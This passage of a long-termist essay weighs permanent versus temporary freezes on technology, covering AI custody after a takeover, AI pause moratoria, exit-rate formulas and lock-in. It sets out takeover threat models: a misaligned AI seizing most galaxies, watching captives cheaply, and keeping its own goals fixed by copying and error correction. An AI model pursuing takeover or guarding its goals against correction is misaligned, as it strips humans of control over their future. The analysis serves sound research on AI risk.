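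The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett about where most of the future's value would come from. He thinks someone who sets out to create good lives could get far more value from a given amount of computing than economic activity would produce as a by-product, so most of the value would come from whoever does this on purpose. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on something close to his own utilitarian views, and expects less agreement from AIs, whose training might leave them with strange and specific aims. He summarizes this view without arguing for it in detail. Barnett answers that a happy life is worth the same whether somebody creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons. Greenblatt responds that selfish beings would create far fewer such lives.

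Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies with a toy model in which a million possible values fit human moral concepts. Humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, and yours is one. If humans keep control, your value gets a thousandth of the resources. If the AIs have control instead, and hold a thousand values drawn at random from the same million, yours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them. It would then get a thousandth of the resources, so its expected share is one millionth.

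Barnett objects that the same thing happens whenever one generation replaces another, and says that utilitarianism was not really part of human culture 500 years ago. Shah agrees that this is a worry, but a smaller one, because he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI. I think the model's weak point is the random draw, since Barnett argues that training on human writing makes AI values not entirely random. Nobody yet knows how much such training would shape the aims of an AI able to take over the world.

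The answer matters a lot for total utilitarians. If they expect an AI civilisation to be worth 99% as much as a human one, custody still loses 1% of the total, which is 500,000 times Ord's figure for a century's delay. If they expect it to be worth more than a human one, custody is a gain, and Barnett takes that possibility seriously. An AI civilisation could also be worth less than nothing. One commenter expects AIs to spend much more of their time producing than consuming, and suspects that fear and stress might be useful to them while they work. Another reply in the discussion of Barnett's post points out that people who kept control could always build AIs with better values later.

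### If free people would have done badly

The comparison so far has been with the best future humanity could achieve, but without a freeze humanity might fall well short of that. Suppose it had a 50% chance of the best future, worth 1, a 30% chance of a mediocre one, worth 0.1, and a 20% chance of a terrible one, worth −1. The expected value of its future would be 0.33, so on Greaves's reading of potential, a permanent freeze loses only about a third as much as it seemed to. If the best and worst futures were the only possible outcomes and equally likely, the freeze would lose nothing. If the worst were likelier, the freeze would be an improvement.

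Barnett gives some reasons for modest expectations. He thinks that even if people learned how to align AI, they would mostly use it to consume more themselves and would do little for the world as a whole or for later generations. He also points out that most people would rather keep wild habitats natural than intervene to help the animals in them. Human values may also keep changing until the people who settle the galaxies care about nothing we would recognise as good. In that case, preventing an AI takeover might only postpone the loss.

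Greenblatt and Shah are more hopeful. Greenblatt expects human preferences to change far more over the next ten million years than they have over the last two thousand, and he expects careful reflection to make them converge. Shah thinks people may soon be able to choose their values and culture much more deliberately than they do now. These views and the pessimistic one are all guesses about people who don't exist yet.

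Lower expectations don't make a pause look worse next to a permanent freeze, because they reduce the loss from both.

A permanent freeze would also preserve today's poverty and factory farms unless the AI did something about them. Someone who thinks the present world contains more suffering than happiness, counting animals, would see the freeze as an endless harm and might prefer a risky future with some chance of getting better.

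### How much an AI would leave

A freeze that looked permanent might still end, and what people could do then would depend on what the AI had done in the meantime. In this comparison, c is the share of the reachable universe's resources that the AI has claimed and will not give back. If the AI stayed at home, c would be close to zero. If it expanded, c might be very close to 1 within a few years of its first launches, long before its ships arrived anywhere.

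People released from a freeze could not catch up with an AI that had already begun expanding through space. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that a superintelligence would reach technological maturity much faster than it spreads through space, so ships launched later would be no better. If the AI sent probes in every direction at nearly the speed of light, people released thirty years later would remain about thirty light-years behind. The AI would reach almost every galaxy first, so an early release would recover little more territory than a late one unless the AI chose to give some back.

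Researchers have mostly estimated how little an AI would lose by sparing humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, which is consistent with Ord's rate of about 1 part in 60 billion for a month's delay. In the discussion of Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also considers the resources needed to guard against people. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it.

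These are estimates of the resources needed to keep people alive, not of what an AI would choose to leave them. An AI that spares everyone might still take more than 99.9999999% of everything. But a tiny share could be enormous by human standards. A billionth of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate is 20 galaxies. If a galaxy has around 100 billion stars, the sun is about 1 part in 2 × 10^21 of the stars in those 20 billion galaxies.

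*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the fullest published argument that humans would get only a sliver of the reachable universe. It counts about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation could colonise, fewer than Ord does. AIs trained on human writing might care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would probably save from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. Humanity would then survive and perhaps flourish on its sliver. The AIs might not forbid people anything, so this need not be custody or even a technological freeze, but on the total view it loses nearly as much as a permanent freeze. The essay compares this outcome with waiting perhaps 1,000 years before building superintelligence and then getting far more. At Ord's rate, the wait would lose 1 part in 5 million.

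Some readers of the essay doubted that even the sliver was safe. One repeated Yudkowsky's analogy about a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take about the same share of the builders' resources as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars. Others replied that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than one person, and that people do spend money on saving endangered species. Another reader thought this outcome very fragile, since AIs would let humans die out if they cared slightly less and would share real power if they cared slightly more.

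An AI that cared a little about people might still leave them nothing. If it cared only about how all the matter in the universe ended up, it would have no reason to make an exception for Earth, however small the exception. The argument that it would leave people a sliver assumes that it cares at least faintly about those who already exist, and nobody can yet test whether a system able to take over would.

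*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that if humans get more than that, they will get it early, during the transition, while AIs still lack an overwhelming advantage. People released from custody later would have very little to bargain with.

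## Temporary, indefinite and permanent freezes

A temporary freeze eventually ends, and people go back to developing new technology. A permanent freeze never ends. An indefinite freeze begins with no set end and will turn out to be either temporary or permanent. The people who start one can't know which, and their descendants a thousand years later may not know either.

The AI Futures Project's plan has a set end, since superintelligence is supposed to arrive in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox say in a post about the plan that the intervening decade is meant to keep "the whole thing reversible". Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty is indefinite. Bostrom considers both permanent and temporary halts. In his simplest model, he compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, and in later models he considers how long to wait.

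In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says he would rather have a moratorium than a pause. He takes "pause" to mean that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Either could be temporary, but only the pause would end if nobody acted. He wants the burden of proof to fall on those building superintelligence because nobody has yet shown that it would be safe or that most people want it.

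*Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a long-term global moratorium from measures that slow AI down. One participant in the discussion finds it very hard to say how long a moratorium could last, but thinks one lasting well beyond decades would be desirable if feasible.

### The right to end a freeze and the ability to end it

A treaty can give people the right to end a freeze, but they may still be unable to resume development. They need to want to resume it and have institutions that let them do so. They also need materials, energy, territory and enough surviving knowledge to start again. A century is long enough for everyone who has built an advanced chip factory to die, and written instructions may not replace what they knew.

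The wish to leave is the easiest of these to overlook. *What is lock-in?*, a post comparing definitions, cites Ord's "desired dystopia", a world that people want only because they are misguided and that falls far short of what they could have had. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, describes how rulers could create one. With advanced enough technology, they could choose the next generation's preferences, and they would not need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel. An AI could do the same to people in its custody, who might then be fully able to leave but never try.

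Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for arrangements that are very hard to undo, but disagree about whether to define it by what people can do or by what is likely to happen. In *The Precipice*, Ord says lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that this leaves out rulers who could change course at any time but never will, a case he considers central. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a study of how long institutions run by AI could last, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the related objection that it is hard to say what options a being has if somebody designed it to dislike certain changes. They consider a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome has become far less uncertain, but admit that this definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful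 society that remains open to argument.

Revisability and exit rate are separate, useful ways to describe a freeze. Whether a freeze is revisable depends on what the people in it can do, and its exit rate is the probability that it ends. A revisable freeze can have an exit rate close to zero if nobody wants to leave it, while custody under an unreliable AI can have a high exit rate even if the people in it have no power to end it.

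### Expected loss at a given exit rate

The exit rate, x, is the chance in any given year that a freeze ends and development resumes. A freeze lasts 1/x years on average, so if x is 1%, the average is 100 years. The delay loss, e, is the share of humanity's potential lost with each year of waiting, about 1 in 5 billion on Ord's estimate. These two numbers are enough to calculate the expected loss from delay if x stays constant and nothing else goes wrong during the wait.

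Let K be the share of their present potential that people in a freeze can expect to keep. This year there is a chance x that the freeze ends, in which case they keep all of it. Otherwise they lose a share e and start next year in the same position, with a potential 1 − e times as large. So

K = x + (1 − x)(1 − e)K.

Solving for K gives x / (e + x − ex). The product ex is far smaller than either e or x and can be dropped, which leaves K = x/(e + x). The expected loss is whatever they don't keep:

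expected loss from delay = e / (e + x).

The fraction e/(e + x) can also be read as the chance that a given distant galaxy moves out of reach before the freeze ends.

The table gives this loss for several exit rates. The last two columns cover the case where humanity never leaves Earth and ends on a fixed date. As before, they assume that value soon reaches a plateau far above today's level, so the loss is the expected share of the remaining time spent under the freeze.

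| Chance of exit per century | Average wait | Loss, reachable universe | Loss, a billion years on Earth | Loss, a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 years | 0.002% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 100 million years | 2% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 50 million | 5 billion years | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |

For anyone who expects humanity to reach the stars, an indefinite freeze therefore sacrifices little of humanity's potential if it has any appreciable chance of ending. With an exit chance of only 1 in 1,000 per century, people would wait 100,000 years on average, about twenty times as long as writing has existed, and lose 0.002% of their potential. The loss reaches half only when x, the yearly chance of exit, falls to about e, or 1 in 5 billion.

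The formula holds e constant over billions of years, which is close to what Ord calculates. At a constant rate, a billion-year delay loses 18% of the galaxies and a ten-billion-year delay loses 86%. Ord gives about 20% and 80%.

Earth's lifespan matters more. People frozen on one planet have perhaps a billion years before the sun makes it uninhabitable. If their chance of leaving the freeze is 1 in 5 billion a year, they would probably still be frozen then. If they died out at that point, the expected loss would be about 84% instead of 50%. The chance of exit would have to be about 1 in 1.3 billion a year to bring the loss down to 50%. At the faster exit rates in the table, Earth's lifespan makes almost no difference.

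### If the exit rate changes

A real exit rate would vary over time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes forces that could raise or lower it. A moratorium could provoke a backlash, or let computing power pile up while many developers wait just below the forbidden level, ready to race once it lifts. But people might come to see a long moratorium as normal, and investors might stop betting on its end, making it easier to maintain over time.

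A freeze can become permanent even if its exit rate never reaches zero, as long as the rate falls fast enough. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure only ten years in power. They use those ten years to make the next twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, however long it lasts. They would have about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which takes 27 stages. With a steady 10% chance of losing power every ten years, they would have only about 1 chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the 10% chance per stage also halved with each new stage, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

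The same could happen to a ban on technology if each generation of enforcers made the next generation's job easier.

### When nobody knows the exit rate

The harder problem is that people starting a freeze don't know its exit rate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that apply here. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and so knows how often a given kind of institution survives but not what will happen in any single case. This observer would know the exit rate, while everyone else also has to guess which kind of institution they have.

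The chance of permanence, q, is the probability that a freeze meant to be temporary never ends. If it does end, suppose that it does so at an exit rate x. Then

expected loss ≈ q + (1 − q) × e / (e + x).

Suppose a freeze has a 1% chance (q) of being permanent and otherwise a 1% chance of ending each year. The permanent case contributes a loss of 1%, while delay contributes about 1 part in 50 million, or 500,000 times less. At this exit rate, the two losses are equal when q is 1 in 50 million, so for nearly any q that people could credibly estimate, the loss from permanence would be far larger than the loss from delay.

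Averaging the exit rates gives a badly wrong answer. In this example the average rate is 0.99% a year, and the formula for a known exit rate then gives a loss of about 1 in 50 million, as if the freeze could not be permanent. The correct method is to calculate the loss in each case and then average the losses.

People living in a freeze will gradually learn whether it is likely to be permanent, because a permanent freeze is more likely than a temporary one to last a long time. Of 10,000 freezes with the odds just given, 100 would be permanent and 9,900 would have a 1% chance of ending each year. After a century, about 3,600 of the 9,900 would remain, and a freeze that had lasted that long would have a 2.7% chance of being permanent. After 500 years, only about 65 of the 9,900 would remain, and the chance would be about 60%. After a thousand years, it would be more than 99%.

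A society that wants to keep q low should therefore worry well before year 500, while it can still affect the people, institutions, knowledge and resources that an exit requires. The freeze has not necessarily got worse with age. Its founders accepted a 1% risk, and their descendants are finding out that they are among the unlucky.

The steep rise to 60% depends on assuming only two kinds of freeze. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 freezes are permanent as before, 900 are slow to end, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, and 9,000 have a 1% chance. After 500 years, about 10% of the surviving freezes are permanent and 84% are slow. The slow ones will last another 10,000 years on average, losing 1 part in 500,000 of the potential. Five centuries without an exit would then be strong evidence that a freeze is slow, but only moderate evidence that it is permanent.

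In calculations, q should also cover exit rates that are above zero but far below e, because a freeze that takes a trillion years to end loses nearly as much as one that never does. Someone with no idea of x might regard every power of ten between 1 in 10 and 1 in a trillion a year as equally likely, though nobody has good grounds for exactly that distribution. Their expected loss is about 21%, roughly the probability that x is smaller than e, and most of it comes from those cases.

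### Could AI custody have an exit rate of practically zero?

No human regime has come close to permanence. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and that the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their allies destroyed it. Japan once suppressed the use of guns almost completely, a freeze of a single technology, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper attributes such endings to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, social or technological change, and rebellion. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove nearly all of these causes.

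A regime run by software has no successor with other ideas, because software doesn't age. A government that controls the whole world has no foreign enemies. AI soldiers and police loyal to the regime won't join a coup, and a regime with a large enough technological lead can prevent anyone else from developing a technology that threatens it.

The regime also has to keep its own aims from changing. Preventing copying errors is the easy part. If a computer stores three copies of each piece of data and goes by the majority, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. Keeping copies of the whole system in many places would let it survive any local disaster.

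Learning is a harder problem, because an AI has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the original version and restarting it to judge difficult questions. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Versions that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If a line of thought still changed the system's goals, the regime could forbid anyone to pursue it, and in the extreme case could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

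They don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien encounters, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they suggest a probability of at least 20%.

It matters a great deal whether a freeze lasts millions or trillions of years. If an AI kept people frozen for a million years on average (an exit rate of 1 in a million a year) and left the stars untouched, humanity would lose about 0.02% of its potential through delay. Their surest claim is therefore compatible with a small loss. Humanity loses most of its potential only if custody lasts billions of years or the AI takes the galaxies in the meantime.

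*AGI and Lock-in* is also about institutions that people build with AI they have learned to align, and it expressly leaves out what would happen after a misaligned AI took over. Much of its argument still applies to that case. A custodian could back itself up, correct errors and watch its captives as well as any loyal system could. It could preserve its own aims by copying itself, so it wouldn't have to solve the problem of giving an AI human aims. It would face a version of that problem if it wanted to build a more capable successor.

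The motives of an AI enforcing a freeze might change before its hardware failed. A human regime could make the ban on technology its purpose, but an AI would more likely impose the ban as a precaution against rivals. Once the AI had settled every star system within reach, people on one planet would pose very little threat, and it might well stop holding them back, though almost nothing would be left for them to claim.

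### Ways out

People living under a custodian are unlikely to free themselves by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated that, at 2022 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing had historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and they expected AI to make society far richer as well. They doubted that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone this closely, because it could concentrate on weapons, the growth of rival powers and unauthorised space travel. A custodian that banned all new technology would have to watch more than that, but still much less than everything.

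A natural disaster is also unlikely to end the AI custodian's control. Ord estimates that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The most serious threat is that an asteroid strike or a huge eruption fills the sky with dust that blocks the sun for years. People would starve while the AI ran on nuclear power, so the disasters most likely to disable it would probably kill the people under its control first.

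Alien civilisations could overpower any regime on Earth, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider them the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable arrangement. But the models they rely on predict that we won't see aliens for billions of years. If aliens were the only way to end the regime and arrived after five billion years on average, the exit rate would be 1 in 5 billion a year, and the delay would already lose half of the future's value. This also assumes that the aliens would free the people living under the regime and hadn't settled the galaxies themselves.

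The custodian could also change its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think minds that reflect seriously on ethics might reach similar conclusions even from very different starting points. If so, a custodian that kept reflecting on ethics might decide to let people go, but one that wanted to protect its present aims would have reason to avoid such reflection.

MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible even though history has always been in flux. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest. He thinks the main causes of past upheaval, such as the deaths of rulers and new inventions, could end. This answers the objection that constant change makes any lock-in impossible, but it doesn't establish when, or whether, a particular arrangement will become locked in.

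In a LessWrong discussion of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader accepts that one culture might dominate a single star system but not many, because settlements that can communicate no faster than light would change in different directions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that each settlement could carry an exact copy of the original aims and agreed rules for settling differences. The objection has little force for AI custody, since the captives and their guards can share one planet. Drift among distant settlements might produce an AI that sympathised with the captives, but to help them it would have to come back and overrule the guards.

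MacAskill, like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, mostly argues that such arrangements are possible and that somebody may want them. An AI that spares people might have no interest in freezing them for ever. Nobody can derive an exit rate from these arguments, but they make it unreasonable to treat q under custody as negligible. Someone who gave custody a 20% chance of lasting trillions of years would expect to lose about a fifth of humanity's potential, however quickly custody would otherwise end.

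People could also use the same methods on themselves. MacAskill thinks that both sides would probably want some treaties enforced by AGI, because these would spare them the losses of economic conflict or war. Such a treaty would work only if each country could verify that the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. The AI guarding a ban on superintelligence could be instructed to stop enforcing it if, say, two-thirds of the world's adults voted to resume development. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways of keeping options open. If the drafters left out the vote, or the AI misread it, a ban that everyone had joined freely could have an exit rate as low as a custodian's.

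## How a temporary freeze could end in permanent loss

People who intend a freeze to be temporary could still lose the whole future in two ways. They might never lift it, which has probability q, or a disaster with no recovery might strike before they do. The excess risk, h, is how much the freeze raises the yearly chance of such a disaster. The two dangers need different remedies. A fixed end date could bring q close to zero without changing h, while a stockpile of food and vaccines could lower h without helping anyone lift the freeze.

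### Why people might never lift a pause

Bostrom lists a short moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could backfire. Governments might also keep extending a pause without calling it permanent, so nobody would have to decide never to resume.

One possible cause of a permanent freeze is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount near events far more steeply than distant ones. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who resolves to go in and then balks at the cold water. Suppose that resuming development has an immediate downside of 10 units, mostly danger, and brings a benefit of 15 units ten years later, and that people divide the value of anything t years away by 1 + t/10. Fifty years before the planned date, they value the downside at 1.7 units and the benefit at 2.1, so they plan to resume. When the date arrives, the downside is 10 and the benefit only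 7.5, so they postpone it by another fifty years. They could repeat this forever. People who discounted at a constant yearly rate would not change their minds just because the date had arrived.

People with perfectly consistent preferences could also postpone for ever. Bostrom imagines that the very old and the very sick, who would gain most from resuming soon, never have influence over the decision. Waiting a few decades suits the people who do, and once those decades have passed, a new cohort takes their place and has its own reasons to wait.

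Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep a pause from becoming permanent in a world with many developers. If the leading company pauses to take extra care, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. He expects it to be harder to end if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. But a loosely enforced one would leave the work to covert programmes and the least cooperative states. Closing every loophole therefore makes a ban more effective but also raises q.

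A long ban could also destroy the ability to resume. In the 2000s, American weapons engineers had to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, their predecessors had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The engineers eventually succeeded, after expensive delays. People invented every lost technique once without instructions, so the loss of skills seems more likely to lengthen a freeze than to make it permanent. It would do more harm if resumption were repeatedly postponed, since each generation would find resuming slower and more expensive than the last.

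### Barnett on indefinite pauses

Matthew Barnett, who defended the value of AI civilisations in the debate described earlier, has made the fullest case that a pause might drag on. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This is not an estimate of q, because it includes the chance that governments impose such limits at all, and because the limits need not last for ever.

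Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes pathogens more dangerous also ended quickly. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit.

Barnett thinks an indefinite AI pause could happen in three ways. Governments could write one into law from the start. They could extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which he compares to the United States, where nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990 although new plants are legal.

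He expects governments to extend a pause by default. If they require proof that an AI is safe, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", since the AI might hide its intentions. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump, and the more frightened people will be of lifting it.

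These precedents show that a ban can last for decades, but not that it can last much longer. The test ban has lasted since 1963, but even a ban with a 1% chance of ending each year would have had a 53% chance of lasting that long. A country might also gain much more from building advanced AI than it does from testing bombs in the open air.

Barnett thinks this temptation would make a long pause very hard to sustain. Governments all want to tax capital, but they can't get rid of tax havens because any country that defects gains so much. A country that defected from an AI pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Enforcement would also get harder with time. He estimates that people will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's proposed agreement would allow anyone to use. That much computing cost roughly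 $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might gain only a decade. He concludes that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state.

If such a state were stable, people might over the centuries come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable, until an outside shock killed them all. Barnett doesn't find this particularly plausible, but he thinks people who care about the long-term future should hesitate to push for a regime that might end this way.

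His argument suggests that q is small without a world government, because a pause would probably break down within decades. Under a world government, the pause might last, and q could be much larger. An overall estimate of q therefore depends mostly on how likely a world government is.

Many of those who replied to Barnett thought it very unlikely. One reader argued that states and their citizens would sooner give up a pause than accept totalitarian rule to maintain it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Another reader put the chance of a worldwide pause at zero, arguing that ten governments would all have to agree. If each had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would is about 1 in 10 million. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, but a third reader pointed out that the governments would be responding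 to the same facts about the same technology.

Other readers thought a pause could last without a police state, since nearly every country has prevented human cloning and a strong enough taboo might do the same for AI. Barnett replied that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas someone who had trained a human-level AI could copy it almost for free, and that few people are disgusted by chatbots. One reader expected treaties and the monitoring of chip factories to be enough. This reader also doubted that hardware would keep improving if a ban made it ten times as expensive, since profits from chip sales pay for the improvements.

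In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate over pausing AI on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. He expects any pause to end once people can train a dangerous AI on a laptop. When he entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, its predicted date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to no later than 2070. But he is only partly reassured, because California has in effect stopped people from building houses, and he suspects that a hundred years ago everyone would have said this was impossible without a very competent police state.

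David Manheim, who argued in the same debate for strict oversight of powerful AI, came away mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was not convinced that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. But a freeze is most likely to become permanent if people never agree that it is irrelevant, either because they still think the danger is real or because they have come to like the world as it is.

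### Whether one society is enough

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill considers a different kind of stagnation, in which growth stops because people run out of new ideas or have too few children. He doubts that it would last forever, because the world contains many societies whose cultures change, and only one of them would need to start growing again to end it. Barnett makes a similar point about a voluntary pause, writing that "all it takes is one successful defector nation".

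A freeze is much less likely to last if many countries decide independently whether to end it. Suppose each of 100 countries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resuming technological development each year. Any one of them would wait a thousand years on average, but the chance that at least one resumes in a given year is about 9.5%, and the average wait for the first is about ten years. The freeze would then become permanent only if every country's chance of resuming fell close to zero.

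The argument weakens if the countries' decisions are linked. If they all stopped because they believe the next step would kill everyone, they will tend to make the same decision about resuming. If an international body can punish whoever resumes, then in practice that body decides for all of them. MacAskill's stagnating societies lack the means or the will to grow, but nobody is stopping them. An enforced ban is designed to prevent the exceptions his argument relies on.

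Even when the argument works, the first society to resume may be the one that worries least about safety. Under the exit formula, the freeze would then be over whether or not the pause had achieved anything, and a race among the others to catch up could lose more than the delay did. The police who enforced a pause might also remain after it ends. Barnett points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and he worries that the habits of a totalitarian enforcement regime might outlive the ban in the same way.

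### Disaster during the wait

The loss formula for an indefinite freeze assumed that nothing goes wrong during the wait. To drop that assumption, let K again be the share of their potential that people in the freeze can expect to keep. Those who stay in it for another year now survive with probability 1 − h, and still lose a share e to delay, so

K = x + (1 − x)(1 − h)(1 − e)K.

All three rates are small, so their products can be dropped. Then K = x / (e + h + x), and

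expected loss = (e + h) / (e + h + x).

Disaster and delay enter the formula in the same way, as a yearly charge on the future, so it is easy to compare them.

Ord estimates the risk from natural catastrophes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. Almost all of this comes from supervolcanic eruptions, and he puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century. If a freeze has a 1% chance of ending each year, the expected loss from natural risk is about 1 part in 10,000 of humanity's potential, while the loss from delay is 1 part in 50 million. The loss from natural risk is therefore about 5,000 times as large, and would still be 500 times as large if Ord's estimate were ten times too high.

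This counts all the natural risk as added by the freeze, which is right only if a society that kept developing would soon have protected itself, perhaps by learning to deflect every asteroid and feed everyone through a volcanic winter, or by settling other planets. If that society would have stayed just as vulnerable for the length of the freeze, the freeze would add no risk in those years, though it would still delay that protection. A frozen society could also reduce some of the risk with present technology, for example by storing several years' food.

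The risk from human-made dangers depends on what the freeze stops. Ord estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the century from 2020, and that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The table adds these dangers one group at a time. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant during the freeze and that continued development would have removed it.

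| Dangers that continue during the freeze | Chance of catastrophe per century | Expected loss, average wait 100 years | Expected loss, average wait 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only delay | 0 | 0.000002% | 0.00002% |
| Natural events | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Also nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Also engineered pandemics | 3.6% | 3.6% | 27% |

A complete freeze holds weapons and biotechnology at their present level, so it belongs somewhere between the last two rows. Nobody would invent a worse pathogen, but over time more people would learn to make the ones that present methods allow. A pause on AI alone lets biotechnology advance, which puts it closer to the bottom row, or below it if the danger grows. It also lets vaccines, air filters and the detection of new diseases improve, which a complete freeze would not. Which pause has the lower h depends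 on whether attackers or defenders gain more from another century of biology.

Some people think the danger is greater than Ord does. Alexander gives a chance of more than 50% that, without AI, people will within a century "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", most likely because of synthetic biology. Humanity could recover from economic ruin, so only part of his figure counts towards h. If a fifth of that 50% were irrecoverable, the risk would be 10% per century, and a pause with a 1% chance of ending each year would lose about 9.5% of humanity's potential. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at around 20%. On these figures, a century without AI could carry about half the risk it avoids, and the risk from AI would remain afterwards unless people had used the time well.

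How long to wait therefore depends heavily on h. Bostrom describes a simple model by Damon Binder, in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background risk would lower it. Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. With only natural background risk, the best time to launch is about 88 years from now, when the launch risk has fallen to 1 in 100,000. With all the dangers in the table, it is about 32 years from now, when the launch risk is 0.35%. The delay loss is too small to change either answer. No one knows whether safety work would keep cutting the risk at a steady rate for that long, and Bostrom expects it would not.

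### Aschenbrenner's argument that stagnation is risky

So far h has been constant, but growth might change it. In *Existential risk and growth*, a 2020 working paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argues that economic growth can make the world more dangerous at first and safer later. On his account, stopping partway would leave people stuck in the "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy them and too little wealth to spend heavily on protection.

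In his model, people can work on ordinary goods or on safety, and researchers can improve either. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises with consumption, C, and falls with the output of safety goods, H:

yearly risk = k × C^a / H^b

Here k, a and b are constants. A larger a makes growth more dangerous, and a larger b makes safety spending more effective. If a and b are equal, doubling both C and H leaves the risk unchanged, so the risk falls only if safety spending grows faster than consumption.

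In the model, people have a reason to shift effort from consumption to safety as they grow richer. A poor society gains a lot from a little more consumption and puts most of its effort there. In a rich one, extra consumption adds little, and everyone has more to lose by dying. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why richer countries spend a larger share of their income on health. The shift toward safety makes risk rise, peak and then decline. Aschenbrenner names this pattern after Kuznets curves, the inverted U shapes that economists use to describe how inequality or pollution changes with income.

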